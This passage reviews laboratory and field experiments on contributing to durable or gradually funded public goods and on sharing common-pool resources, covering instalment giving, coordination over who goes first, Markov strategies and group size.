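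When the initial stock was between 5 and 20 units, contributions in the full game and the one-period game did not differ significantly. When it was zero, members of three-person groups gave an average of 9.5 units in the full game and 6.5 in the one-period game, compared with an equilibrium contribution of 2.4. More than half of the first-period excess over equilibrium therefore remained in the one-period game, where future rewards and punishments were impossible.

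The largest difference came at a stock of 35, where members of three-person groups added 4.2 units each in the full game but withdrew 7.5 in the one-period game. This comparison is less informative because only unusually cooperative groups reached that stock in the full game, whereas the experimenters assigned it in the one-period game. Battaglini and colleagues attribute the difference to a few groups that invested heavily. They ran the test only for the reversible game, so it does not explain why irreversible stocks were so far above the Markov prediction.

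### Giving in instalments

*Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007) tested whether people give more if they can contribute in several rounds. In the game, each of three students started with six chips worth 10 cents each. Each chip in the group account paid 5 cents to every member, up to 12 chips, at which point the project was complete. Some groups had one round to contribute and others had four. In some sessions, completing the project also earned each member a 10-cent bonus.

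In a single round, a self-interested student would give at most two chips to secure the bonus, so the group could not reach 12. With four rounds and a bonus, each student can give one chip per round and stop if anyone falls short. A student earns 90 cents by following this plan and at most 85 by departing from it. Without the bonus, self-interested students should give nothing, however many rounds there are.

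Duffy and colleagues ran four sessions of each treatment, with 15 students per session. Each student played 15 games and changed groups between games.

| Average group contribution, in chips | All games | First five games | Last five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, bonus | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Four rounds, bonus | 6.5 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| One round, no bonus | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.2 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
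| Four rounds, no bonus, no feedback | 4.2 | 6.1 | 2.5 |

Having four rounds roughly doubled contributions, with or without a bonus. The bonus mattered less than the theory predicts. With four rounds, groups completed the project in 38 of 300 games with the bonus and 18 of 300 without it. Only one group completed it in a single round.

Students responded to what others gave. In the four-round game with a bonus, they contributed in 38 per cent of cases after another member had given in the previous round, compared with 14 per cent when nobody else had. This fits Schelling's idea that small steps build trust.

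However, trust does not seem to explain the whole increase over the one-round game, because about three fifths of it remained when students learned nothing about the others' contributions until the end of the game. Groups in that treatment gave 4.2 chips, somewhat less than with feedback, but the difference was only marginally significant. With four sessions per treatment, the experiment provides better evidence that extra rounds help even without feedback than that feedback makes no difference.

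Duffy and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be part of the explanation. When the best contribution is zero and nobody can withdraw, every mistake raises the total, and players have four chances to make one in a four-round game. The decline in contributions over the 15 games is consistent with this, although it could also mean that students became less willing to cooperate. Mistakes would also raise the stock in Battaglini and colleagues' irreversible game, but contributions in that game increased with practice.

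### Deciding who goes first

Instalment plans require people to agree on who gives and when. Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, studied this problem with an indivisible good that the group obtains only if it collects enough tokens by a final date. They proved that if there are more periods than tokens needed, and some further conditions hold, the group must provide the good with positive probability. In the experiment, the students' behaviour matched the symmetric Markov equilibrium in several ways. It also resembled a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

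*Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination* (Choi, Gale and colleagues, 2008) reports a follow-up experiment that varied who could see whom. Three students each had one token and three periods in which to give it, and the good required two tokens. If the group provided the good, every member received the equivalent of two tokens.

When no student can see the others, nobody giving is an equilibrium, because one token alone achieves nothing. This changes if student A can see student B and there are no other links. If B gives in the first period, A knows that one more token will provide the good and that the third student has not seen B's contribution, so A gives. B expects this and is willing to give first, so nobody giving is no longer an equilibrium.

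The students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. Those who could be seen but could see nobody tended to give early, while those who could see others without being seen tended to wait. Coordination was harder when two students were in identical positions, because neither had an obvious reason to go first. Differences between agents can also determine who gives in the war of attrition, but these students differed in what they could see, not in their costs or benefits.

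If the group needs the good repeatedly, its members can take turns. Riyanto and Roy (2017) found that groups of three did so without communicating when everyone had the same endowment. They seldom took turns when doing so conflicted with efficiency or when endowments were private information. Letting members choose when to move reduced the number of rounds in which they failed to coordinate.

### Using up a shared resource

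People who share a natural resource face a similar problem, except that they build up the stock by taking less rather than by contributing more. Vespa (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, gave subjects a game in which history-dependent strategies could support the efficient outcome. The subjects found it difficult to cooperate even when they had a lot to gain, and their most common behaviour was consistent with Markov strategies. Markov strategies became less popular as the gains from cooperation rose.

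The number of available actions may also matter. Battaglini and colleagues report that, in Vespa's work, cooperation seemed possible when subjects had two actions but not when they had three. They suggest that people find it hard to use history-dependent strategies when they have many possible actions. This could help explain why students in their own reversible game, who could choose any whole number of units within their limits, did not sustain a high stock by threatening to consume it.

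Duffy and colleagues suggest that feedback might have had a larger effect if each student had received 60 small tokens instead of six chips, because finer choices would have let students signal more to each other. More options may make it easier to communicate intentions but harder to agree on what counts as cheating.

In simpler games, people are more likely to base their choices on past play. *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015) reports experiments based on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two possible states. Subjects readily conditioned their behaviour on the current state and what others had recently done. The Markov prediction may therefore have succeeded in Battaglini and colleagues' reversible game partly because that game is more complex.

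Even if people respond only to the stock, these games can in theory have many steady states, as in the nonlinear equilibria of the Fershtman–Nitzan game. *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game* examines this possibility with pairs of subjects who extract a renewable resource in continuous time. The pairs settled at several different stock levels, and simple rules of thumb led to stocks similar to those in the best equilibrium. How aggressively some subjects extracted depended on the initial stock, so a group that starts with a healthy resource may be more likely to keep it.

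Bonfrisco, Russell and colleagues (2024) report in *Averting Depletion in a Two-Player Common Pool Resource Game* that being seen and expecting future encounters affect cooperation.

### Larger groups and people outside universities

Groups of three or five students are a limited test of theories about road networks or industries. Many of the models predict that free riding becomes much worse in groups of ten or more. *Herd Behaviour in Public Goods Games* (Pereda, 2024) gives one reason for caution about extrapolating from small groups. Its model, in which people adjust their giving to match what the rest of the group gives, reproduces patterns like those in experiments with 100 people but not those in experiments with 1,000.

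*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports a much larger experiment outside universities, with 2,591 villagers in 134 Honduran villages. They played a public-good game for ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, and no stock carried over between rounds. Contributions soon separated into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged afterwards. Averages and medians can hide this split. The split would have a larger effect with a durable good, because a group that gives more each period moves further ahead in its total stock.

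The experiments with durable or gradually funded goods also leave out features central to other models. In the games used by Battaglini and colleagues and by Duffy and colleagues, each contribution adds a known amount to the total, and nothing wears out. The results therefore cannot show how people respond when luck hides effort, as in Georgiadis's team project, or when improvements arrive at random, as in Curello's model. Battaglini and colleagues also used only one continuation probability, so their experiment does not test the predictions about patience. They propose varying that probability and the depreciation rate, and adding a bonus for reaching a target.

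Students in the irreversible durable-good game went far beyond the single-agent level, where research stops in Curello's model. However, they could see one another's contributions, and most of them gave more after others had done so. A laboratory version of Curello's game would help show whether people still go beyond that level when they can see only the improvements.
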